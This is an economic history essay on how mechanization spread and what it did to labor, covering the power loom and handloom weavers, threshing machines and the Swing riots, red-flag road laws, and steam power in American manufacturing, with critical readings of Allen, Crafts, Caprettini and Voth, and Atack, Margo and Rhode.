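To find out whether this was enough to justify building a mill, Allen calculated the return on a mill with 100 looms and a ten-horsepower steam engine, which cost about £4,530. The return is the rate r at which ten years of profits are just worth the cost of the mill:

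K = Σ (pq − costs) / (1 + r)^t, for t = 1 to 10

where K is the cost of the mill, p the price of a piece of cloth and q the number of pieces made in a year. Investors expected a return of 10 to 15 percent. At the average prices of 1800–14, a mill with dressing machines reached that range once its looms averaged 36 to 38 picks a minute, very close to what Horrocks's loom achieved. At 30 picks the mill would have lost money.

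Allen then repeated the calculation as if weavers had earned only a building laborer's wage. Cloth would have cost 249 pence a piece instead of 279, only 11 percent less. But the yarn in each piece cost 189 pence, so the amount left for everything else would have fallen by a third, from 90 pence to 60. With this smaller margin, a loom needed to run at about 64 picks a minute to be worth buying, a speed looms did not reach until around 1820.

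In Allen's account, cheap yarn raised hand weavers' pay, which made a crude power loom profitable, and the mills that used it paid for the improvements that later ruined the weavers. The average speed of power looms rose to about 76 picks a minute with Richard Roberts's improvements of 1822, 100 by 1836, 130 in 1842 and 200 by 1860. Allen concludes that the power loom might never have been invented without the weavers' prosperous years.

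The calculation explains well why Horrocks succeeded commercially, but Allen goes too far in concluding that exceptionally high wages led inventors to work on the power loom. Cartwright spent most of his fortune on the loom before 1793, when weavers earned about as much as laborers by Allen's own estimates. Allen also argues that rising wages encouraged the first spinning machines, but Humphries and Schneider (2019) find in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* that hand spinners' wages did not rise in the decades before the machines appeared.

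### How far the loom caused the fall in pay

The power loom can't explain most of the early fall in weavers' earnings. Between 1806 and 1820 their weekly pay fell by 59 percent, yet in 1820 Britain had only 14,150 power looms. If those looms ran at a hand weaver's speed for 72 hours a week, they did the work of about 21,000 full-time weavers, which is less than a tenth of all cotton weaving. Meanwhile, another 56,000 people had taken up the handloom. Too many weavers and poor trade during and after the Napoleonic Wars probably lowered pay more than machines did. *The Industrial Revolution* attributes none of the distress around 1813 to the power loom, which it describes as still at an early stage.

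Power looms became much more important after 1820. If the 100,000 power looms of 1833 averaged between 76 and 100 picks a minute, they did roughly half of the country's cotton weaving. This was about thirty years after Horrocks's patent, and nearly nine-tenths of the peak number of hand weavers were still at work. The number of hand weavers did not fall to half its peak until about 1840.

Low pay did much to keep so many handlooms in use. A manufacturer who sent yarn to cottages did not have to pay for a mill or an engine, and as weavers accepted less for each piece, a power loom saved him less. Weavers also had few alternatives. Cotton mills hired mostly women and young people for weaving, and in 1820 they employed only 11,000 weavers. Many hand weavers disliked the idea of factory work, where an overseer would control their hours. At home the whole family could work around the loom and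 stop for meals when it chose.

The linen industry in Ulster is a good test of how much wages mattered. By the 1840s, power looms had largely displaced hand weavers in British cotton. The same looms could weave linen with small changes, but Ulster manufacturers still used handlooms. A contemporary whom Allen quotes explained that when a man would weave for a shilling a day, a power loom could hardly work more cheaply. After the famine of the 1840s, deaths and emigration reduced the number of workers, wages rose, and manufacturers began to install power looms for the coarser linens. Low wages seem to explain the delay better than ignorance of power looms or resistance to them.

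Hand weaving also lasted longer for fine and patterned cloth. Horrocks's loom could make only coarse calico, and engineers took until about 1820 to adapt power looms to medium-grade cloth. Fine yarn breaks more easily, and every break stops an expensive machine. Patterned cloth requires raising different warp threads in a complicated order and often changing colors, which a person could do more easily than an early machine. Short runs of a fashionable pattern also gave a mill owner less cloth over which to spread the cost of setting up the loom.

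### What mill weavers learned

Improvements to the loom account for only part of the later saving in labor. Bessen (2008) studied American mills making coarse cotton cloth in *More Machines or Better Machines?*. A weaver in these mills in 1902 produced more than 25 times as much per hour as a hand weaver a century earlier. The best evidence comes from the payroll of one weaving room in Lowell, Massachusetts, which used the same 144 looms from 1835 to 1855.

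Output per loom hardly changed over those twenty years, from 3.9 yards an hour to 3.8. But the average weaver went from running 1.8 looms to 3.4, so output per weaver rose by 2.9 percent a year. Bessen attributes at most 0.3 percentage points of this to inventions and other technical improvements, and about 0.1 to replacing more expensive labor with machines. Most of the rest came from what weavers learned. An experienced weaver could spot a problem before it damaged the cloth, mend a thread quickly and plan her movements so that several looms did not stop at once.

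In 1842 the mill gave each weaver a third loom. The weavers could not keep up, and managers slowed the looms by about 15 percent. Output per loom took around a year and a half to recover, rising in early 1844 after the mill had cut the rate per piece twice. Bessen considers whether the weavers were just working harder. If so, output should have been highest in the first months, when the mill still paid the old rate and extra effort earned the most. The timing is good evidence that skill mattered, though the weavers may also have worked harder once they had the skill to do so.

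Inventions contributed more over the whole century than in Lowell's middle decades, and Bessen estimates that learning accounted for a third to a half of the century's technical change. The proportion may have been different in Britain, where wages were lower. Owners there had less reason to lose months of output to training, and British weavers generally ran fewer looms than American ones.

### Petitions, machine-breaking and the state

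Handloom weavers first asked Parliament for a minimum wage. More than 130,000 people signed the petition in 1807, according to Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers*, and Parliament rejected the proposal the next year. Thousands of weavers went on strike in 1813. Organizing a strike was then a crime, and the authorities jailed the strikers. That year Parliament also repealed the old laws that let magistrates set wages.

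The Luddites, who claimed to follow a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811. They first attacked knitting frames, hand-powered machines invented about two centuries earlier, and complained mainly about low pay and employers who made shoddy stockings. In 1812 the attacks spread to wool-finishing machines in Yorkshire and to mills with power looms in Lancashire. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. After trials at York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men.

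Weavers' anger also fed the campaign for the vote, which fewer than one in ten men had before 1832. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and troops broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Weavers were still petitioning in 1835, when a parliamentary committee collected extensive evidence of their poverty. It calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings had bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and only 103 pounds in 1818–25. Parliament still did not set a minimum wage.

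None of this delayed the power loom for long. The fire that ended Cartwright's experiments may have delayed the technology by a few years, because there was only one large mill to destroy at the time. By contrast, the number of power looms rose almost sixfold in the seven years after the Luddite trials. Weavers slowed the machine's spread much more by accepting very low wages than by resisting it.

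### Engels' pause

The weavers clearly lost, but it is harder to establish whether British workers in general did. In 2009 Allen called the early decades of the nineteenth century, when output grew but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) stagnated, "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who in the 1840s accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. In a widely repeated version of the comparison, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 percent.

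Crafts argues that these figures exaggerate the gap, because the 46 percent should have been 39 and Allen's own price index gives a rise in real wages of 18 percent rather than 12. Crafts then recalculated the comparison with newer estimates of national income. The table sets output and earnings to 100 in 1770 and shows labor's share as the percentage of national income that went to workers.

| Year | Output per worker | Real earnings | Labor's share (Crafts) | Labor's share (Allen, 2009) |
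|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 59.0 | 48.3 |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 114.3 | 60.7 | 49.9 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 59.2 | 49.0 |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 65.3 | 47.4 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 60.2 | 44.4 |

Crafts and Allen reach opposite conclusions about labor's share because they adjust wages for different prices. Labor's share is total wages divided by the value of everything produced:

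labor's share = (w × L) / (p × Y) = (w / p) / (Y / L)

where w is the money wage, L the number of workers, Y real output and p the average price of that output. The formula therefore needs wages measured against the prices of what Britain produced. Allen did not have those prices in 2009 and used the cost of living instead. The two moved differently because Britain produced and exported a great deal of cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper quickly, while workers spent much of their pay on food.

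Crafts has the better measure on this point. He estimates that labor's share of income was slightly higher in 1830 than in 1800, and that over the whole period profits rose mainly at the expense of landowners' rents. He concludes that real wages grew slowly because productivity grew slowly. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 percent of workers even in 1851, so great advances in those industries had little effect on average productivity. The population was also growing fast enough that, in earlier centuries, it would have lowered wages by about a quarter.

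But in Crafts's figures, real earnings, meaning what wages could buy, still rose by less than 5 percent between 1800 and 1830. From 1820 to 1840, as power looms spread, output per worker rose by 24 percent and real earnings by only 14 percent. The gap had nearly closed by 1850. The pause was therefore more a stall in living standards than a transfer of income from workers to everyone else. Wage averages can also miss the hand spinners, because women who couldn't find work had no wage to include.

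Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the kind of machinery and on who held power. An employer decides whether to hire another worker by how much that person would add to output, and a machine that takes over tasks can reduce that amount even while it raises average output per worker. In their view, wages rise after automation if it creates enough work in related trades, or if new technology gives people new tasks. Spinning machines created work for weavers. When the power loom arrived, spinning was already mechanized, and few other industries were growing fast enough to absorb the weavers. Average weekly pay across the cotton industry fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 108 in 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson find that new tasks became important only with the railways of the 1830s and were not widespread until after about 1850.

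They also argue that workers did not share in the gains because most could not vote or bargain collectively. Employers could agree not to hire each other's workers, while the law punished workers who organized. This probably held down pay in the mills, but the timing of reform does not fit the end of the pause well. Real earnings rose by 17 percent in the 1840s, two decades before Parliament gave the vote to large numbers of urban workingmen in 1867. Growing demand for labor better explains that first recovery.

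Total employment in the cotton industry also recovered, but slowly. It fell from 427,000 people in 1831, counting both mill workers and handloom weavers, to about 330,000 in 1847, then rose to 455,000 in 1862. By then almost all cotton workers were in factories, and someone who had learned to weave by hand in 1805, when the trade was at its height, would have been over seventy.

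## Threshing machines in England: riots and road laws

Farm laborers in southern England delayed the threshing machine more than the Luddites delayed the power loom, though probably by years rather than decades. British farmers took about a century after the first practical machines appeared to give up threshing by hand almost entirely. For much of that time, so many people in southern parishes were short of winter work that replacing them with machines saved little.

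### Threshing by hand

Threshing loosens grain from its husks after the harvest. Laborers did it with a flail, a handle joined by a swivel to a second piece that swings down on the grain (University of Reading). They worked on barn floors through the winter, when farms had little other work for them. Threshing was dusty and exhausting, but it supplied up to half of a laborer's winter income, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). One landowner from Canterbury counted 23 barns in a parish without threshing machines and estimated that at least 15 men could find threshing work there until May.

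Inventors had trouble imitating the flail. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, describes a machine tried in 1753 that broke the ears off wheat and barley instead of clearing them of grain. Another, in the late 1770s, bruised the grain so badly that it lost much of its market value. Andrew Meikle, a Scottish millwright, built the first successful machine in 1786. It fed the sheaves between rollers to a fast-turning drum that beat out the grain.

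A waterwheel or horses walking in a circle turned the drum. Caprettini and Voth estimate that horse-driven machines raised output per worker fivefold and water-driven ones tenfold. By 1850 two horses and six men could thresh about 160 bushels of wheat in a ten-hour day, while a man with a flail could thresh five or six. The machine therefore cut the labor for 160 bushels from about 29 man-days to six, and it got 5 to 10 percent more grain from the same crop.

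### Why southern farmers kept the flail

The threshing machine spread quickly in northern Britain. Collins's *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* reports that the Carse of Gowrie, a farming district in eastern Scotland, already had 61 machines in 1793–94. By 1815, about thirty years after Meikle's invention, most large grain farms in southern Scotland and northern England had one.

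Caprettini and Voth say adoption started slowly elsewhere because early machines were expensive and unreliable, and that it sped up after 1810, when prices fell. But *The Early Threshing Machine* describes a machine that worked well enough that its design changed little for a long time, and northern farmers bought it even at the early prices. So the machine's faults can't be the main reason southern farmers still used flails a generation later.

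A better reason is the Poor Law, under which each parish supported its own unemployed with a local tax that fell heavily on farmers. Suppose a man earned 9 shillings a week threshing and would receive 6 from the parish if unemployed. A farmer who replaced him with a machine would save 9 shillings in wages, but the parish as a whole would save only 3. If that farmer paid a tenth of the tax, his neighbors would pay most of the 6 shillings.

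These figures are hypothetical, but they would explain why, as Collins reports, some parish authorities paid farmers to keep using the flail. Other farmers kept using it without being paid to. One in Northamptonshire, whose parish had long been short of work, used a machine only when his men would rather do anything else than thresh.

### The Captain Swing riots

In August 1830 laborers in Kent began destroying threshing machines. The unrest took its name from "Captain Swing", the invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. It spread across 45 counties, and by the end of 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents, including arson, looting and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

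The harvest had been poor, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Laborers also had older grievances. Landowners had enclosed much of the common land as private fields, so families who had once kept a cow or some sheep there now depended almost entirely on wages.

The government used soldiers to end the riots. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities spared most of the condemned. But Collins reports that many farmers put their machines away to placate the laborers, some by choice and others because their landlords told them to.

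### How much of the unrest the machines caused

Nobody counted threshing machines at the time, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, from January 1800 to July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, most of them for farms whose equipment included a threshing machine, and added machines listed in official surveys of agriculture. They compared this evidence with records of the riots in 9,674 parishes.

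Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded threshing machine and in 13.6 percent of the others. Each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more incidents in a parish, after adjustment for population density, occupations, distance from the first riot and other differences. The average parish had 0.31 incidents.

Some of this is unavoidable, since laborers could only smash threshing machines in places that had them. *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2019), an earlier version, therefore separates attacks on threshing machines from other incidents. About three-quarters of the additional unrest took other forms, such as arson, so the machines seem to have made laborers angrier in general.

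Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine, which would hide part of the effect. To deal with this, Caprettini and Voth used soil as an instrument, meaning something that affects riots only by changing how many machines farmers bought. In England heavy clay was hard to farm for wheat, and wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably. Compared with a parish that had no heavy soil, one with nothing else had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer incidents, after adjusting for other differences. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of a machine:

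−0.218 / −0.034 ≈ 6.4 incidents per machine.

This is far larger than the first estimate, partly because newspapers mentioned so few of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in an advertisement for a threshing machine.

But 6.4 incidents per machine is probably too high. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines in the data would account for some 3,800 incidents, but the data contain only about 3,000 from all causes. Missing machines can't explain the excess, because adding them would lower the estimate per machine but leave the total unchanged. The margin of error is wide, from about 3 to 9.5 incidents per machine, but even if machines caused every incident, the average would be only about 5. Soil may also have affected unrest in other ways. For example, wheat districts may have had more laborers who depended on winter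 wages, or may have suffered more from the bad harvest.

Caprettini and Voth looked for such differences and found that parishes with light soil had not been more violent before 1830. This is reassuring, but their records for the previous seventy years included only 610 cases of arson and 69 attacks on machines. There is good evidence that threshing machines caused some of the riots, but the share could be anywhere from under a tenth, on the first estimate, to most of them.

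The effect on jobs looks smaller than the anger would suggest. In an official survey of 1834, unemployment averaged 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and the gap was about 2 points wider for each recorded machine. (The published article gives 5.5 and 7.6 percent as winter unemployment rates, but its table puts the average winter rate at 12.8 percent, so those two figures appear to be the seasonal gaps.) Farmers had put away many of the machines by then, so the survey may understate what laborers faced in 1830. It also leaves out people who still had work but for fewer days.

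Laborers who could find other work had less reason to riot. In the half of parishes nearest to one of fifteen manufacturing towns, a threshing machine was associated with a third as much additional unrest as in the more distant half. The association was also much weaker where landowners had enclosed little common land. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because soil predicts machines too weakly within these smaller groups to rule out other explanations. Parishes near towns may have differed in many ways besides the number of nearby jobs.

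### Whether the riots slowed the machines

*Rage Against the Machines*, an early working paper (Caprettini and Voth, 2017), makes a much stronger claim about resistance in its abstract. It reports that in areas affected by the riots, the adoption of technology and the rate of patenting "slowed down for decades thereafter". If this were right, a few months of violence would have held back farm machinery for a generation.

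The claim is missing from the December 2019 version and from the article published in 2020. The published article measures machines only up to 1830, so it cannot make a comparison with later years. Authors drop results for many reasons, including a journal's length limit, so the omission does not prove the claim wrong, but the published article cannot be cited as a source for it.

It is also hard to tell whether the riots themselves reduced the buying and patenting of machines, because they were worst in districts with many underemployed laborers and few factories nearby. Even without riots, farmers there would have had less reason to buy machines, and there would probably have been fewer engineers to patent them.

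Collins gives better evidence that the pause was shorter. Farmers put threshing machines away after 1830, but by the second half of the decade the machines were spreading faster than before. Into the 1860s, some employers still remembered the riots and took care not to displace too many laborers at once. Many began by threshing only their wheat by machine and kept the flail for barley. Resistance seems to have stopped machines for about five years in the places it affected, and then made their return more gradual.

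### The return of the machine, now with steam

Collins connects the faster spread of threshing machines after 1835 with a growing demand for farm labor. A new Poor Law in 1834 restricted relief outside the workhouse. It was now often cheaper for employers to keep a man on the farm than to support him and his family in the workhouse, so they found him other work. In five Norfolk districts, the number of able-bodied men on relief fell by 20 percent between 1835 and 1840. After 1850, laborers left the countryside in large numbers, and farmers who had once worried about idle men in winter now had trouble finding enough workers.

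Steam made the machine more useful at about the same time. A portable engine stood in the farmyard and drove the thresher by a leather belt. At a contest in England in 1853, an American thresher with a six-horsepower engine averaged 64 bushels of wheat an hour, according to Farm Collector. The competing English machines threshed little more than a third as much. The American machine's hourly output was about four times that of the two-horse machine of 1850, though everyday output on a farm was probably lower than in a contest.

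Portable equipment also made machine threshing practical for small farms, which could not justify buying a machine they would use for only a few days a year. The Science Museum Group's *Model (scale 1:4), of double blast steam powered threshing machine* represents an 1860 design that owners moved from job to job. One machine could therefore serve many farms, with each farmer paying only for the days he used it.

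By the 1880s machines threshed all but a small fraction of Britain's grain, and steam was their most important source of power. Collins considers the evidence too weak to trace the spread precisely between the 1780s and the 1880s, so we have no reliable shares for the years between and can't calculate a 10–90 lag. We can say only that machines took about thirty years to spread across large farms in the north and about a hundred to thresh nearly all the country's grain.

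### Steam engines on public roads

The last stage of this spread, from 1851 to 1880, overlapped with some of the most restrictive laws Parliament ever passed against a machine. These laws applied to traction engines, which were steam engines that could drive themselves along a road and pull a load.

The Locomotive Act of 1861 set speed limits and let people ask the government to ban engines from local roads by day on the grounds of danger or nuisance. According to John Agnew's history of these laws, the bans increasingly interfered with farm work from 1862. Under a ban, a plowing engine could not go by road from one field to the next in daylight. The Home Secretary maintained that he had to impose a ban whenever the chief constable confirmed the complaint.

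Owners and makers of farm engines campaigned against the bans, and Parliament changed the law in 1865. The new act lowered the speed limits to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. It also required at least three attendants for every engine, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag and signal the driver to stop if a horse seemed likely to panic.

The Independent (2015) attributes the 1865 act to intense lobbying by railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages. Both may have lobbied, but from Agnew's account the red flag looks more like a compromise, in which engine users accepted a warning to horses in the hope of traveling by day. They got only part of what they wanted, because local authorities soon imposed new restrictions in at least five places. An 1868 order in Hampshire kept engines off the road from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. in summer.

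Parliament eased the rules in 1878, cutting the distance to 20 yards and letting local authorities decide whether to require a flag, according to Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023). The law did not specify the flag's size, so Henry Hewetson, who sold Benz cars in England, had his son carry an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil. The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* then exempted vehicles weighing less than three tons, provided they gave off almost no visible smoke or steam. The exemption covered motorcars, but heavy traction engines remained under the old restrictions.

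These laws cannot have delayed the switch to threshing machines much. Horses usually pulled the portable engines and threshers of the 1860s from farm to farm, so the rules for self-propelled engines did not apply. Even a traction engine could travel eight miles in two hours at the country speed limit. The daytime bans were a bigger obstacle, especially for steam plowing, because the engines had to move between fields often. But farmers finished replacing the flail while the restrictions were in force.

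The Independent also repeats one writer's claim that the 1865 act stopped innovation in road vehicles for more than 25 years. But steam carriages had already failed once before the act. Walter Hancock's carriage made 158 trips in London and carried 2,980 passengers in about a month in 1836, yet such services had disappeared well before 1861. The law may have discouraged people from trying again, though nobody can say how many. The possible delay is much shorter for the gasoline car. Carl Benz patented his in Germany in 1886, and foreign cars began reaching Britain in small numbers in the early 1890s, so the old rules delayed them by at most ten years and probably about five.

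## From workshop to powered factory in the United States, 1800 to 1904

*Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) estimates that American manufacturers made almost nothing with powered machinery in 1800. By 1904, it estimates, establishments that used inanimate power, nearly all of it steam, produced about 94 percent of the country's manufactured goods by value. The 1800 estimate can only be roughly right, because waterwheels already drove flour mills and sawmills. Most other goods came from small workshops, where an artisan and perhaps an assistant or two made the whole product with hand tools.

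American records show how engines spread. In the 1890s the government also measured how long it took to make hundreds of products both by hand and by machine, so we can estimate how much of the saving in labor came from power and how much from other changes in the factory.

### Counting establishments and counting workers

*Steam power, establishment size, and labor productivity growth* (Atack, Bateman and Margo, 2007) uses samples of thousands of census returns to measure how widely manufacturers used power.

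| | 1850 | 1860 | 1870 | 1880 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishments using steam | 6.8% | 14.6% | 20.1% | 20.5% |
| Establishments using water | 26.4% | 24.1% | 14.8% | 12.3% |
| Establishments using either | 33.2% | 38.7% | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| Workers in places using steam | 17.7% | 24.1% | 40.8% | 50.9% |
| Workers in places using water | 26.6% | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.7% |
| Workers in places using either | 44.3% | 50.0% | 57.9% | 59.4% |

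(In 1880 another 4 percent or so of workers were in places that used both, and only the last row includes them.)

The share of establishments that used power barely changed in thirty years because hand workshops stayed numerous, but the share of workers in powered establishments rose steadily because employment was moving into large establishments with steam engines. Even the share of workers includes people who worked by hand in a building with an engine.

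Half of all manufacturing workers were in powered establishments by 1860. Those establishments produced more per worker, so they probably accounted for half of output somewhat earlier. The 1904 estimate measures output rather than workers, so we can't join the two series to calculate a 10–90 lag.

No returns from individual establishments survive for the years after 1880, but *Growth and Diffusion of Power in Manufacturing, 1838–1919* (Fenichel 1966) gives national totals.

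| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Steam's share of all power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1838 | 36,100 | – | – |
| 1869 | 1,216,000 | 1,130,000 | 52% |
| 1879 | 2,185,000 | 1,225,000 | 64% |
| 1889 | 4,581,000 | 1,255,000 | 78% |
| 1899 | 8,741,000 | 1,727,000 | 81% |

Total capacity more than tripled between 1879 and 1899, so probably much of the remaining shift from hand to powered production happened in those two decades. Water power also kept growing, as it had in Britain until about 1870. Paper mills in particular kept using it, and in 1919 it still supplied 46 percent of their capacity.

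### Why large establishments used steam first

In 1880, 63 percent of workers in factories (establishments with at least 16 workers) worked where steam power was used, compared with about 26 percent of workers in smaller establishments.

Part of the reason was that American water power, like Britain's, was cheap but limited to suitable sites (Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, 2001, *A General Purpose Technology at Work*). A manufacturer who outgrew a site could expand the water supply only at great expense, while one who used steam could install a bigger engine. Large establishments were also more often in cities, where many had no access to water power (Atack, Bateman and Margo, 2006, an earlier version of the census study).

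Steam's fixed costs, which included skilled maintenance and someone to feed the boiler, also favored large users, as the threshold model predicts. Large engines produced more power for what they consumed. Engines averaged 48 horsepower in factories that used steam, against 25 in smaller establishments. Among steam users, 41 percent of factories had more than one boiler, compared with 11 percent of smaller establishments. Having more than one let them clean or repair a boiler while another kept the machines running. Reliability mattered more to large establishments because they were more likely to operate all year, including times when a stream might not flow strongly enough.

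But steam also made establishments larger. If a machine greatly speeds up one step, the owner may need more people for the steps before and after it. Some of the relationship between size and steam therefore exists because establishments grew after they installed an engine.

Flour and lumber mills show why many small producers stayed with water even as steam improved. *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses about 80,000 census records from 1850 to 1880 to trace individual mills from one census to the next. New mills were four times as likely to use steam as existing water-powered mills were to switch to it.

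Only 2 percent of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850, so old mills refusing to change cannot explain a delay of decades. Hornbeck and colleagues attribute the delay to what they call recurring lock-in. Each new generation included many small mills that could start more cheaply with a waterwheel than with steam. Some of them grew until steam would have suited them better, but by then they had paid for a dam and a wheel that they could hardly resell. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that switching to steam cost a mill about two months of revenue, about 90 percent of which was the lost investment in water power.

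They then simulated a new technology that was cheap to install but more expensive to run. It spread quickly despite the same switching costs, because small new mills chose it from the start. This result depends on their model of how mill owners made decisions, but the census records support the first part of the argument, that new mills did most of the switching. However, the delay was in replacing water power rather than muscle.

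### The Hand and Machine Labor study

A census return could record that a factory had a steam engine, but not which tasks the engine performed. In 1894 Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll D. Wright, to compare hand and machine production. One concern was that the people who remembered the old methods were dying.

Wright's staff spent five years on *Hand and Machine Labor*, a report of nearly 1,600 pages published in 1899. It covers 626 manufactured products, each defined as narrowly as "50 dozen regular taper, triangular saw files, 4 inches long". For each product, agents visited modern factories, consulted payrolls and questioned managers. They then looked for people who made the same thing by hand, and found some still at work for about a quarter of the products. For most of the others, they relied on old records, one of them from 1813, or on people who had once done the work.

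The agents listed every task in order, with the workers, tools, source of power, time taken and labor cost. They also matched each hand task to the machine tasks that did the same work. The tables were so complicated that Wright's office could not calculate the average time saved. More than a century later, Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode digitized the tables and calculated it.

Wright wanted the most modern factories and the most old-fashioned hand methods, and left out popular goods such as bicycles that nobody had ever made by hand, so the products were not a random sample. The hand records were on average almost thirty years older than the factory records, and memories of how long a task took could easily be wrong. Agents also scaled all the times to a standard quantity, though a craftsman making a hundred items might not have worked the way he did when making one.

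### How 72 tasks became 173

Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, show how the work changed for one of the products, 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced calf shoes. The hand record describes a shoemaker making a single pair to order, and the machine record describes a factory making 1,500 pairs. The shoemaker's work had 72 tasks and the factory's had 173, of which 80 used steam.

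Some of the shoemaker's tasks disappeared in the factory. The shoemaker traced each customer's feet and carved a pair of lasts, the wooden forms on which he shaped the shoes. Carving took 54 minutes a pair, or about 91 hours for 100 pairs. The factory bought lasts from suppliers and used them for thousands of pairs, but they came in standard sizes, so customers gave up shoes made to fit their own feet. The suppliers still had to make the lasts, though this took very little labor per pair of shoes.

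Factory workers still sorted leather by eye and cut many of the parts with knives and scissors. Steam drove the machines that trimmed leather, made eyelets, nailed heels and polished the finished shoes. A worker at the trimming machine held the shoe upside down against a revolving blade, and a moment's carelessness could ruin the shoe.

The factory also divided some tasks and combined others. Selecting the leather went from one task to eight, because the parts of a shoe no longer came from one hide. A heavy sewing machine did in one operation what the shoemaker had done in two with different awls. Workers also had new tasks, such as feeding the steam engine's boiler and maintaining the machines.

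Across 610 products, the tasks in machine production had these origins:

| Origin of the machine task | Share of machine tasks | Share of these using power |
|---|---|---|
| The same task as in hand production | 46% | 47% |
| Part of a hand task that the factory divided | 15% | 62% |
| Several hand tasks combined into one | 4% | 81% |
| Several hand tasks rearranged into several others | 2% | 66% |
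| New | 33% | 37% |

Only about 4 percent of hand tasks disappeared completely. Many of the new tasks were supervision, inspection and packing, which factories needed because no single worker was responsible for the finished product.

Atack and colleagues argue that the new tasks increased the demand for labor, since they took 16 percent of working time in machine production, while the abandoned tasks had taken only 3 percent in hand production. But these percentages are of different totals, because machine production needed only about 14 percent as much labor to make a whole product. For a product that took 100 hours to make by hand, the abandoned tasks had taken 3 hours, and the new tasks took only about 2.

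New tasks therefore replaced little of the work lost in making a given quantity of goods. At these rates, output had to grow more than sevenfold before a trade needed more workers. The manufacturing workforce still grew enormously over the century, and most of that growth must have come from selling far more goods.

### How much of the saving came from power

To separate the effect of power from other changes, Atack and colleagues compared 4,405 matched operations, each a task or small group of tasks that did the same work in hand and machine production. They left out every product whose hand version used any inanimate power, which reduced the 626 products to 551. On average, an operation in machine production took 17.2 percent of the hand time, nearly a sixfold gain, but factories used power in only 55 percent of these operations.

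The basic comparison is between powered and unpowered operations in making the same product:

ln(machine time / hand time) = product effect + matching effect − 1.037 × powered + error

"Powered" is 1 if the factory used steam or water power in the operation and 0 otherwise. The product effect captures anything that sped up all the work on one product, and the matching effect adjusts for operations that the factory had divided or combined. The coefficient of −1.037 means power cut the time by a further 65 percent, since e^(−1.037) is about 0.35.

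The average of the left-hand side is −1.761, which corresponds to the 17.2 percent. Power's share of the gain is its effect multiplied by how often factories used it, divided by the total:

(1.037 × 0.552) / 1.761 ≈ 0.325, or about a third.

The same figures imply that a typical unpowered operation took about 30 percent of the hand time, and a typical powered one about 11 percent. So even where factory workers used no power, they worked more than three times as fast as hand producers. (The "third" is a share of the proportional reduction. A share of the hours saved would depend on whether we counted power or the other changes first.)

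This estimate may overstate the effect of power, because owners had most reason to buy machines for operations where they expected the largest savings. Atack and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument, something that made power more likely without otherwise affecting the time saved. They took the main verb in each description of the hand work, such as "cutting" or "marking", and gave the list to a historian of technology on their team. Without looking at the study, the historian judged which of these actions could technically be mechanized by the end of the nineteenth century. The mechanizable actions included cutting, sewing and stitching, but not overseeing, finishing or marking.

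Factories were 32 percentage points more likely to use power in operations on the list. When Atack and colleagues used only this difference to predict the use of power, the estimated effect of power shrank from −1.037 to −0.749, and its share of the gain fell to 23.5 percent. The margin of error runs from about 13 to 34 percent, so the two estimates are compatible. The 23.5 percent figure may still be too high, because repetitive actions such as cutting and stitching may have gained more from specialization than other operations did, even without power.

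Some of the remaining gain came from division of labor. The average worker performed almost half of a product's operations in hand production and 9 percent in machine production. In a further regression, two measures of division of labor accounted for 16 percent of the gain and power for 35 percent. Larger production runs, shorter working days and other measured differences accounted for another 15 percent, and about a third remained unexplained. Only the estimate for power is supported by an instrumental variable, so the others are correlations. Power may also have encouraged division of labor, in which case part of the 16 percent was an indirect effect of power.

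The sample consists of unusually modern factories, so it probably overstates the total gain in output per worker. That gain averages 1.8 percent a year over the century, compared with about 1.5 percent for American manufacturing as a whole. Atack and colleagues see no reason why the sample should distort the share of the gain that came from power, but it might, because ordinary factories may have used power in fewer operations than leading ones.

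Estimates made from census returns by a different method are similar. Atack and colleagues calculate that the spread of steam explains 25 percent of the growth in output per worker in factories between 1850 and 1880, and 11 percent in smaller establishments. The figure for factories rises to 41 percent if the effect of the extra equipment that came with steam is included.

### What happened to skill

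Many people at the time thought craftsmen were becoming servants of the machine. Atack, Margo and Rhode's *De-skilling* tested this by sorting 1,703 job titles from the same study by how much training each required. The table shows the average share of working time that skilled workers supplied.

| Operations | Hand production | Machine production |
|---|---|---|
| Those in which the factory used power | 44% | 8% |
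| Those in which it did not | 43% | 18% |
| All | 44% | 13% |

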